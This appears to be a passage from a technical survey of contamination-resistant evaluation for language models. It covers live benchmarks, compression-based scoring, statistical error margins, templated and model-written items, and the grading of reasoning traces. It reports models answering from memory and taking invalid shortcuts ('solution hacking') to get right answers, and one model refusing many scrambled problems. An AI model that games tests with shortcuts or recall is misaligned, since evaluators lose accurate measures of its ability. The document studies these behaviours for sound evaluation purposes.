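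*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) also automates collection, and its team runs every model five times with the same prompts and agent software. On the 57 tasks from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3% and GPT-5.2 second with 64.4% (SWE-rebench leaderboard, 2026). For some of these tasks, the team began to supply the names of functions that the tests call, which removes the kind of unstated requirement that spoiled items in SWE-bench Verified. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports a later batch of 110 tasks from March to May, and Harbor (2026), a site that distributes agent benchmarks, hosts a July edition. By contrast, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are fixed, had reached 97% by September 2026 (Vals AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

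LiveBench, by White and colleagues (2024), covers mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction-following. It combines questions from recent sources with harder versions of tasks from older benchmarks. An evaluator should read its results by category, because the overall average mixes items that have new content with items that only change the form of older tasks.

### Scoring new text by compression

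Unlike all of these benchmarks, Uncheatable Eval doesn't need an answer key or a set of tests. It measures how well a model predicts newly published text, such as a news article, so the correct answer is always the next word in the text. The evaluator only has to look up the probability that the model gave that word.

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, turn these probabilities into a compression rate. A standard technique called arithmetic coding can store a token that a model gives probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so predictable text takes less space. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T that takes up n bytes, the number of bits B and the compression rate CR are

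B = −Σ log₂ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

CR = 100 × B / 8n

The factor of 8 converts bytes to bits. Suppose a 12-byte text has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The tokens take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits and the original text takes 96, so the compression rate is 6.25%. A lower rate is better. Dividing by bytes makes the rate comparable between models that split text into different tokens.

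The July 2026 dataset has 7,000 samples in 14 categories, including news, fiction, scientific papers and code. Of 80 models, Gemma-4-31B had the lowest average rate, 6.00%, followed by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base at 6.24%. Qwen models were strong on scientific papers and code, and the RWKV family did well on general text for its size.

A low rate is less clearly a sign that a model is useful. Models that compressed technical text better also scored higher on the general-knowledge test MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.884 (−1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly). But size alone explains about 91% of the variation in compression, and larger models tend to do better on MMLU, so a buyer who knows the parameter count may learn little more from the compression rate. The method also requires token probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide. Tan and colleagues restrict it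 to base models, which haven't gone through post-training, so it can't show whether a finished assistant follows instructions or completes a task.

### Questions about events that haven't happened

An evaluator can ask a model to forecast an undecided event, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting, and score the forecast once the outcome is known. Unlike the answer to a competition problem, the outcome is unknown to everyone when the model takes the test. No training set could contain it, so the evaluator doesn't need to trust the developer's stated cutoff, and even a model with web access can't look it up.

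Evaluators often score such forecasts with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. One outcome is weak evidence of how good a probability forecast was, so the evaluator needs many questions on unrelated events. Ten questions about the same election provide much less evidence than ten about different matters.

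ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues launched in 2024, issues new rounds of questions and updates its scores as events resolve. Models change so quickly that the one tested may be outdated by the time its score arrives. A six-month question put to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 would have produced a score in October, by which time GPT-6.1 Sol led MathArena. Short questions give faster results but can't test long-range forecasting. Newer models can't be tested on old rounds because the answers are already public.

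An evaluator can avoid the wait by asking about events that happened after the cutoff but before the test. FreshBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, tests both how well models predict events and what probabilities they give to texts of different dates. A test on past events, though, is again only as reliable as the stated cutoff.

In mathematics, evaluators may be able to guarantee that no answer has leaked without waiting for answers to appear. ArXivLean, another part of MathArena, requires proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Its items currently come from results in recent papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads the September 2026 edition with 47.2%. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that future items could be open problems, with the model free to prove either the statement or its negation. Nobody could have leaked the answer, and the program could check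 a proof at once. But if every model failed, the evaluator wouldn't know whether the problems could feasibly have been solved.

### What a recent date doesn't guarantee

Outsiders usually can't verify a training cutoff, so SWE-rebench uses the model's release date, which is public and normally later. It flags a result if any of the tasks are older than the model's release. This rule is sensible, but it flags every result on the day a model comes out, when most people want to know its score.

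Even the release date isn't fully reliable if a developer updates a model without renaming it. Balunovic and colleagues consider this a small risk because they test so soon after each competition. Dekoninck and colleagues add that models' scores are almost always very consistent between editions from before and after the models came out. This is evidence against large leaks, but the editions are too small to rule out a gain of a few points.

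The answer to a new item may also have been online before training. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 problems and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 from AIME and 1 of the 30 from HMMT. Most were easy, and the team concluded that they didn't affect the overall results. The inflation formula c(m − a) supports this. If models would solve 90% of the eight AIME problems without having seen similar versions and 100% after seeing them, the inflation is 8/30 × 0.10, or 2.7 points. It would be much larger if the eight problems were hard. Software tasks have a similar weakness, because a pull request from this month may close a bug report that has been online for years, with a suggested fix in the comments. Newly published text can also contain old passages, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen copies of some of the passages they used.

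Using new items doesn't stop a model from benefiting from familiar patterns, the distributional route. Dekoninck and colleagues ran their own question-writing procedure on older papers to produce almost 6,000 questions, then fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on a larger model's answers to them. On questions from April and May 2026, the Qwen model's accuracy rose by 2.8 points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv, which tests whether models recognise false mathematical claims. The model may have learned some mathematics or how this benchmark words its questions. Any developer can do the same with a published procedure, even when the test items are new.

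### How much a small edition can show

A single competition or month yields few items, so chance has a large effect on the score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 30 questions at 80% correct, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/30) = 0.073, or 7.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 14 points, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy from 66% to 94%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points each way would take about 246 questions.

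Running the model several times on each question helps less than it seems to. With k attempts per question,

SE² = (V + W/k)/n

V measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question, and W measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same question. The two add up to p(1 − p), and extra attempts reduce only W's contribution to the standard error. If the model has an 80% chance on each of 30 questions, four attempts per question cut the standard error from 7.3 points to 3.7. If it always solves the same 24 questions and always fails the other 6, the standard error stays at 7.3 points however many attempts it makes.

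Published error margins often leave this out. Balunovic and colleagues ran GPT-5 four times on each of 130 problems and counted every attempt as a separate observation, which gave an average of 91.3%, plus or minus 2.4 points. If GPT-5 solved the same problems every time, the margin for its accuracy on problems of this kind would be about 4.9 points.

The difference is larger on SWE-rebench, which lists a standard error of 0.66 points for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The model solved 34 of the 57 tasks in all five runs and 17 in none, so its results varied on only 6 tasks. The listed error is small because it measures how much the runs differed. The standard error is about 6 points when the score is used to estimate how the model would do on other tasks like these.

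Comparisons between two models are more precise when both take the same items, because only items that one solves and the other misses affect the gap. Even so, 57 tasks aren't many. Suppose one model solves five tasks that another misses, and misses two that the other solves. The first leads by 5.3 points, the same as the gap between first and tenth place in February, but the standard error of that lead is 4.6 points. MathArena uses this kind of paired test to report ranks as ranges. In 2025, it placed GPT-5 between first and fourth.

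Larger batches reduce the standard error but take longer to collect. For a model scoring 65%, the standard error falls from 6.3 points with 57 tasks to 4.5 with 110. SWE-rebench took more than two months to collect those 110 tasks, and a model released partway through would be newer than some of them.

### Comparing one edition with another

If a new model scores higher in February than an old one did in January, the new model may be better, or the February items may be easier. Results from models tested on both editions can help separate these explanations. AI-Radar (2026) reported SWE-rebench's January results, and six of the models also appear on the February leaderboard.

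| Model | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |

It's unlikely that six models from different developers all improved by this much in a month under the same names. The median rise is 14 points. GPT-5.3-Codex joined in March and scored 58.2% on the February tasks, so it would probably have scored about 44% on the January tasks. Without this correction, it would appear to beat Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 51.7% in January.

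Part of the rise may come from a change in protocol rather than from the tasks. In February, SWE-rebench also dropped its 80-step limit and the worked demonstrations in its prompts. Claude Code, an agent that runs on its own software, gained only 5.5 points (from 52.9% to 58.4%) with the same underlying model, so the new protocol could account for much of the other models' gains. But Claude Code may also have changed between the two runs. SWE-rebench could have measured the effect directly by running a few models under both protocols on the same tasks.

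Subtracting a fixed number of points works badly near 0% or 100%, where scores have little room to move. MathArena instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the chance that model m solves question q as

P = σ(α_q(θ_m − d_q)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1 and all questions in an edition have the same difficulty, with d = 0 for the first edition, an old model that scores 80% on the first edition has θ = 1.39. If it scores 65% on the second, that edition has d = 0.77. A new model that scores 75% on the second edition then has θ = 1.87, which corresponds to 87% on the first, so it is better than the old model even though 75% is lower than 80%.

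MathArena fits all its results together, including those from retired questions, and fills in predictions for questions a model never attempted. GPT-6.1 Sol's overall figure of 80.6% is an average across the active questions, calculated this way. MathArena estimates that GPT-5, the top model a year earlier, would score a little under 20% on the same set.

Testing the same models on several editions of a benchmark can also help expose a leak. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on ArXivMath fell from 64.2% to 45.7% between the September and October 2026 editions, while the other four models in MathArena's main comparison fell by 1 to 7 points. Kimi may have seen some of the September material. But the two editions have only 100 questions in total, so the standard error of Kimi's drop is about 10 points. Harder questions may also lower weaker models' scores more.

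The other way to link editions is to repeat some items, known as anchors. The evaluator can use the anchor results of models that take both editions to work out how much harder the other items became. The anchors have to stay unpublished, but every test through a developer's own service sends them to the developer, so they gradually lose the freshness that the method depends on. Re-running old models on new items avoids this problem, but only while those models remain available and unchanged. Open-weight models that can solve some of the new items are the safest choice because the evaluator can keep a copy.

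## Generating new items by rule or with a language model

Fresh material arrives slowly, so an evaluator who needs more items can use a generator, a program or language model that produces them on demand. Generated items lack the vetting that fresh material has usually had from people such as competition organisers, so the evaluator has to build in checks that each item has a single correct answer and is about as hard as the one it replaces.

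### Templates

The simplest generator is a template, an existing question with variables in place of its names and numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 templates from questions in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. For each question, they marked the parts that could change, listed the values each part could take, and added conditions that the combined values must meet.

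Here is a small template of the same kind:

> {NAME} bakes {N} {FOOD} and packs them into boxes of {B}. Each box sells for {P} dollars. How much does {NAME} earn by selling all the boxes?

Suppose there are 20 names and 10 foods, B is 4, 5, 6 or 8, N is any whole number from 20 to 96, and P is any whole number from 3 to 9. The answer is (N/B) × P. These ranges give 4 × 77 × 7 = 2,156 sets of numbers, but most make bad questions. For example, 50 muffins in boxes of 8 fill six boxes with two left over, so a solver could reasonably count six boxes or seven. Requiring B to divide N leaves only one answer. Requiring N/B to be between 5 and 12 keeps the difficulty steady, because the final step is always a small multiplication.

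These two conditions leave 4 × 8 × 7 = 224 sets of numbers, or 44,800 instances with the names and foods. The smaller figure matters more, since changing muffins to scones doesn't change the sum. If a developer trained a model on 50 random instances, a new instance would have a 1 − (223/224)^50, or about 20%, chance of repeating a set of numbers from training. After 1,000 instances, the chance would be about 99%.

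Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the numbers close to the originals so that the questions would test reasoning more than arithmetic. A program checked that the original values met every condition and gave the original answer. The team then read ten random instances of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two of the tested models had solved.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant clauses to questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. These clauses cut accuracy by up to 65% in 2024, and most models also did worse when only the names and numbers changed. The researchers suggested that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning formally,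 but those models are now several generations old.

### Problems with answers that a program computes

A generator can also build a problem from scratch and compute the answer itself. The survey *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark DyVal does this. DyVal starts from a random directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. In a small example, three points have the values A = 3, B = 4 and C = 5, and two more have the rules D = A + B and E = D × C. The program describes the graph in sentences, writes a question about the value of E, and computes the answer, 35, by following the arrows. The evaluator can make the problem harder by adding points and arrows.

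*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 tasks, from sorting lists to Sudoku. For each problem, a program chooses a size, fills in the details at random, and computes all the correct answers, using a solver for the logic puzzles. It discards problems that have no correct answer and accepts any correct answer when there are several. For example, there are 92 ways to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, so an answer key with only one arrangement would wrongly reject the other 91.

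BeyondBench also limits the size of each problem so that the solution fits within the model's maximum output. Otherwise, an answer that was cut off could look like a failure to reason. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, moving n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, at about 12 tokens each, so eight disks need about 3,060 tokens and ten need about 12,276. With this rule, two models with different output limits may get problems of different sizes, so an evaluator comparing them should use the smaller limit for both.

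Srivastava and colleagues consider contamination negligible because each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. But many of those problems barely differ. For Tower of Hanoi, they count over 10¹⁸ by varying the number of disks from 3 to 12, the letters on the pegs and the starting position. The usual three pegs allow only about 800,000 starting positions across all those disk counts, and new letters don't change which moves solve the puzzle.

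A fault in the program that computes the answer can also make the answer wrong. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes templates for 180 olympiad-level problems. In the one printed in the paper, the solver gets the sides of a triangle, finds a certain length as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and answers with m + n. The program computes the length as a decimal and picks the closest fraction with a denominator below 1,000. Sides of 11, 13 and 4 meet the template's conditions, but the program's formula gives a length of exactly 3388/2505. The correct answer is therefore 5,893, which the program can't return, so a model that solved this instance correctly would be marked wrong. Computing the length as an exact fraction would fix the fault, as would allowing only sides that give a denominator below 1,000.

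### Items that language models write

A language model can vary more than names and numbers. Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025), in *DyCodeEval*, use Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite programming problems in four steps:

1. Propose a setting, such as banking or healthcare.
2. Give each input of the program a meaning in that setting.
3. Rewrite the problem to match.
4. Compare the new problem with the original, and check that the original solution still works.

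If the last step fails, the process starts again. For example, one seed problem asks for a function that splits a string into words, and the rewritten version asks for a function that splits a social media post into words for a recommendation system. The rewritten problem keeps the original solution and tests.

Every rewritten version is a semantic duplicate of its original, so rewriting may catch a model that memorised the wording but not one that learned the solution. DyCodeEval takes its seed problems from HumanEval and MBPP, and Olmo 3's training data contained duplicates of every MBPP item.

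*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLAME, a method for generating new questions from textbooks. An expert first chooses the books and reviews a list of the skills they cover. For each chapter, Gemini 3.1 Pro summarises the concepts and how they depend on each other, writes a chain of solution steps, and then writes a multiple-choice question that the chain answers. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps, the answer and the wrong options, and sends faulty questions back for repair. The solution comes before the question because checking a finished chain is easier than solving the question from scratch.

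The pipeline produced 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance from 84 chapters for $515, or about 28 cents each. Experts solved a random sample of 202 and found three wrong answers, all in machine learning. The 95% interval for the overall error rate extends to about 4%, below the 5% that earlier reviews found in GSM8K and the 6.5% in MMLU. Human checking is the main expense, since experts took 24 minutes per question and would need about 740 hours to review the whole set.

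Islam and colleagues tested for contamination by hiding one wrong option and asking three leading models to reproduce it. The models succeeded less often than on older benchmarks. This is unsurprising for newly written questions, and it isn't evidence for or against contamination by the derivative route, since the models may well have trained on the textbooks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were also among the models tested, so self-bias, a model's tendency to favour itself, could have affected the results.

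### Comparing originals with variants

An evaluator who generates variants of an existing benchmark can give a model both versions and see whether its accuracy falls. Suppose a model attempts 500 pairs, with these results:

| | Solved the variant | Missed the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the original | 340 | 60 |
| Missed the original | 30 | 70 |

The model scores 80% on the originals and 74% on the variants. As in a comparison of two models on the same items, only the pairs with different outcomes affect the gap. If b is the number solved only in the original, c the number solved only in the variant, and n the number of pairs, the drop and its standard error are

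D = (b − c)/n = (60 − 30)/500 = 0.06

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(90 − 1.8)/500 = 0.0188

The drop is 6 points, with a 95% interval of 6 ± 1.96 × 1.88, or about 2.3 to 9.7 points. Treating the two sets of questions as unrelated would widen the interval to 0.8 to 11.2 points.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 500 variants came from 100 originals, five from each, a model that failed one variant would probably fail others from the same original too. With a correlation of 0.5 between results on variants of the same original, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.73. The interval then runs from −0.4 to 12.4 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

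The model may not have memorised all 60 items it solved only in the original. Models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so some items will be solved only in the original and others only in the new version by chance. Running each version several times shows how many of the 60 mismatches are consistent.

### How current models do on variants

Newer models lose much less accuracy than those of 2024 when only the names and numbers in a question change. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models on GSM8K and several sets of variants. They also used language models to write a new story around each question in GSM8K and two existing sets of variants, while keeping its answer. People then checked the results.

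| Variants of GSM8K | Average drop in points | Drop for GPT-5 (medium effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Mixed changes, including distractors (GSM-Plus) | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| New story, same calculation | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| GSM-Symbolic with new stories | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| GSM-Plus with new stories | 13.5 | 9.1 |

The small drop on GSM-Symbolic is hard to interpret because its questions have been public since 2024, and newer models may have trained on them. The large drops on new stories are partly due to a filter that tends to leave harder questions. Singh and colleagues had three other models try each new variant and discarded many of the variants on which all three agreed, since those were probably too easy.

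*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests and ran them on four models, none at the frontier. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and new formatting well, but all four did badly when the tests added instructions that contradicted the task. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions from the AIME competition. It scrambled the text in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing the word order, and told the models how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their accuracy.

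Isolated failures are still easy to find. GPT-5.2's accuracy on one olympiad problem fell from 100% to 60% after a rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another fell from 60% to 30% after typing errors were added. But Štefánik and colleagues chose these cases as examples of drops, so the cases don't show how common such drops are.

Similar tests now exist for agents. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports that all ten frontier models tested did worse on disturbed versions of tasks than on the normal versions. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the normal tasks of one benchmark, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much on the disturbed versions. Each benchmark contributed only 25 tasks, so models with the same normal score may not be equally capable.

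### What a drop can mean

A model may score lower on variants than on the originals because it memorised the originals, because the variants are harder, or because some of the variants are broken. The score alone doesn't show which causes apply, but the model's individual answers often do.

It makes sense to look for broken items first, since they distort every other comparison. The evaluator can ask someone to solve the mismatched pairs without seeing the answer key. Items on which several strong models give the same "wrong" answer deserve particular attention. Human review can still miss faults, as an example from Singh and colleagues suggests. In one question, Arjun takes $1,100 to a shop, buys four packs of crackers at $0.25 each, spends the rest on pretzels at $1 each, and keeps $11 in change. He buys 1,088 pretzels. In the variant, Priya "spent $1100" on similar purchases and has 1%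 of her money left. Singh and colleagues attribute the models' trouble with such variants to the extra step of working out a percentage. But if Priya spent the full $1,100, the correct answer is 1,099, and a model that gave it would be marked wrong if the key kept the original answer.

The original question can also be flawed. Another GSM8K question asks what a man who works five days a week earned in April, but omits the assumption that the month has exactly four weeks. Some models did better on a variant that included it. Such repairs hide part of any drop in scores from the original questions to the variants.

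A score may also drop for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on the scrambled AIME problems mainly because it refused to answer many of them. The score doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong answers, but an evaluator who reads the responses will notice them at once.

If a model often answers a renumbered question with the original answer, it is probably recalling the original question. Singh and colleagues found cases in which a variant's numbers had changed by mistake, yet models still gave the original answer.

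To measure how much of a drop comes from extra difficulty, the evaluator can apply the same changes to questions that the model can't have seen, as Lan and colleagues did with GSM1K. The part due to memorisation is then roughly

M = D(old) − D(fresh)

Singh and colleagues found that rewriting the questions lowered scores by about 5% on part of BIG-Bench Hard, which dates from 2022, but not on a dataset from November 2025. Memorisation could explain this, but the two datasets test different skills, and rewriting may make one kind of task harder than the other. A better control would use new questions of the same type as the old ones.

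Such a control needs many items. If the drop is 6 points on 500 old pairs and 4 points on 500 fresh ones, M is 2 points. If the two sets have similar standard errors, the 95% interval for M is about 5 points either way, so the evaluator can't tell whether the model memorised anything.

Scores also depend on which instances are chosen. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searched templates for the names and numbers that were hardest for a given model. The resulting drops in score were up to five times as large as those from random instances. Such a search is useful for finding out how badly a model can fail, but an evaluator who wants a typical score should draw instances at random and give every model the same ones.

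A leak can raise scores even on unseen items in the same style, as it did for Olmo 3 on MuSR, so the lack of a drop on new items doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean either.

### Judging the generator

The survey by Chen and colleagues proposes six criteria for benchmarks that produce new items.

| Criterion | What it measures | How a generator can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | How often the answer key matches the true answer | A faulty program or ambiguous wording produces a wrong key |
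| Scalability | How many items each unit of cost buys, relative to the size of the original set | Human review costs far more than generation |
| Collision | How much two separately generated editions overlap | A small template soon repeats its numbers |
| Stable complexity | How much the difficulty varies between editions | Some values make the same question much harder |
| Diversity | How much items differ from the originals and from each other | A few rules produce a few kinds of question |
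| Interpretability | How easily people can follow the way an item came about | Nobody can trace exactly why a language model chose its wording |

Fixed rules are easy to inspect but tend to produce similar items, while language models produce more varied items but make more errors. Human reviewers found problems in about 10% of the items from LatestEval, which uses language models to write reading questions about recent texts.

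Two of the definitions are too narrow. Chen and colleagues measure stability as the variance in complexity between generated editions. If a generator made every edition harder than the original by the same amount, the variance would be zero, but models would still do worse on the new items than on the originals, even if they had memorised nothing. Evaluators should therefore also compare the average difficulty of the generated items with that of the originals. The collision measure counts only items that appear in both editions. DyCodeEval does well on it because its wording rarely repeats, even though all the versions of a problem share one solution.

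### Whether to publish the generator

If the generator is public, anyone can inspect its rules, find faults like the one in the triangle program, and produce a new test without relying on whoever made the first. The evaluator can draw a random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) after a model's release and publish it with the score, so others can recreate the same items.

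But a public generator also produces unlimited training data. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, discussed in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), needs problems and an automatic check of each answer. A generator that computes its own answers supplies both. Mondorf and colleagues made models more robust by fine-tuning them on template variants, and harder variants gave more consistent gains.

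Srivastava and colleagues accept this risk because they count only memorising particular problems as contamination. As with Lan and colleagues' probe, that defence doesn't hold when a score is presented as evidence of general ability. The evaluator could test for narrow practice by adding a few kinds of task that the public generator doesn't produce and checking whether the model does much worse on them.

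Štefánik and colleagues are publishing 150 problems with their templates and keeping 30 others, supplied by the organisers of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, for a private test. Developers can practise on the public templates without seeing the test problems. However, the private test is small, because every variant the organisers generate for it is based on one of the same 30 problems.

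## Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Most of the benchmarks described so far mark only the final answer. A model that remembers 160 as the answer to the GSM8K question about a stack of books gets full marks, whether or not it can work out the number of pages. If the grader also marks the model's working, an answer that comes from memory alone should lose its credit.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should check whether a reasoning trace (the steps a model writes before or with its final answer) is valid and faithful. A trace is valid if its steps establish the answer, and faithful if they show how the model actually reached it. A grader can check validity by reading the trace, but faithfulness is much harder to check because the text may not match the model's underlying computation.

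### Marking a derivation

Many developers release only a summary of a model's reasoning trace, so the evaluator usually has to ask the model for a full written solution and grade that instead.

Each item then needs a marking scheme. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft 7-point schemes for 145 competition problems from reference solutions. The scheme for one problem about polynomials gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps. It caps the score at 5 if the proof of the main lemma is flawed, and gives no points for working through specific examples. Experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable, so an evaluator who drafts schemes this way should have someone read every one. Graders also need permission to give full marks for a valid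 method that the scheme doesn't mention.

After a practice round to agree on difficult cases, five people with experience of mathematics competitions marked 435 solutions. For the 41% of solutions marked by more than one person, the scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. This is a realistic standard for a model judge, since even experts using the same marking scheme don't always agree.

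The grader should read the whole argument rather than stop at the first mistake. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts distinguished fatal errors, which invalidate a proof, from slips that a small correction would fix. The models' proofs often contained a slip before the fatal error.

People are too slow and expensive to mark every solution, so most evaluators will use a model judge. They should have experts mark a sample of the same solutions without seeing the judge's verdicts, then calculate how often the judge passes sound solutions and how often it passes flawed ones. They should publish both the answer-only score and the reasoning-checked score, which counts an item only if the answer is right and the derivation is sound.

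### How often a right answer lacks a derivation

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured the rate of what they call solution hacking, in which a model takes an invalid shortcut. A solution is a hack if it uses guessing, recall or a search in place of the step the item is meant to test, and never properly establishes the answer. In one example, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, checked that the percentage fitted, and stopped without ruling out the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). Another model got stuck on the shape of a hanging elastic rope, wrote that it remembered the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification.

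Other cases are more debatable. One item asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated their size, tested numbers in that range, and found six that worked. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of using the number theory that the item was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so multiplying the six together proves that the answer is right. The search also doesn't suggest that the answer had leaked, so a hack rate can't serve as an estimate of contamination.

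In the paper's headline figures, models took shortcuts in 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. These are percentages of all the solutions judged, right or wrong, even though the paper's formal definition of a hack requires a right answer. They also pool eleven models, including GPT-4.1, which the team chose as a weak comparison and which took shortcuts in 60.4% of its solutions. With only the strongest current version from each model family, the figures are 16.1% and 26.3%.

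The share of right answers that are hacks is what matters for a published score, and it ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across the models. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Answer-only score | Right answers flagged as hacks | Reasoning-checked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
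| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 drops from first to third when the reasoning counts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from fifth to second. But with only about 320 items per model, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The grading rule also favours Gemini. A panel of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) flagged solutions by majority vote, but no model judged its own work. A solution by a panel member such as Gemini was therefore flagged only if both of the others flagged it, whereas solutions by models outside the panel needed only two votes out of three.

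To check the panel, the team had PhD-level experts label 300 solutions. The panel agreed with them about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their hack rates as lower bounds. This doesn't follow from the error rates alone, because when hacks are rare, a small rate of false alarms can outweigh the misses. The sample also contained extra solutions that an earlier judge had flagged. However, the team made a separate correction that allows for this. If the judge flags a share F of all solutions, the estimated hack rate is

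H = P × F + Q × (1 − F)

where P is the share of flagged solutions that experts confirm as hacks and Q is the share of unflagged solutions that they find to be hacks. For physics, the earlier judge flagged about 13% of the strongest models' solutions, with P = 0.536 and Q = 0.167. The estimate is 0.536 × 0.13 + 0.167 × 0.87, or about 22%. The correction also raised the rates for mathematics and chemistry, so an undercount on hard problems does seem likely.

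A judge that only looks for incorrect steps is no substitute. Ren and colleagues tried one on 226 solutions with correct answers. It passed 15% of the hacks, because a search for the answer can be done without any incorrect steps, and it flagged 53% of the clean solutions for small mistakes.

The evaluator can also use the instructions to discourage shortcuts. Ren and colleagues told three models that only rigorous solutions would count and let them decline to answer. With the mildest wording, the answer-only score fell from 41.5% to 39.8%, while the reasoning-checked score barely changed (34.7% to 35.1%). The strictest wording removed more shortcuts but also some honest solutions, lowering the two scores to 33.3% and 31.3%.

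### How accurate the graders are

In *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking 1,360 attempts by five models at 272 university-level proof problems. Seven model judges then marked the same work. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%.

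A judge can have a pass rate close to the experts' and still be inaccurate, because the judge's mistakes can cancel out. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate, 72.2%, was the closest to the experts', but it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the sound ones. About 68 of every 100 proofs were sound, and DeepSeek-V3 passed roughly 59 of those and 13 of the 32 flawed ones. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. One algebra proof assumed what it had to show, that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged. An expert gave it half marks for circular reasoning, but all seven judges missed the flaw.

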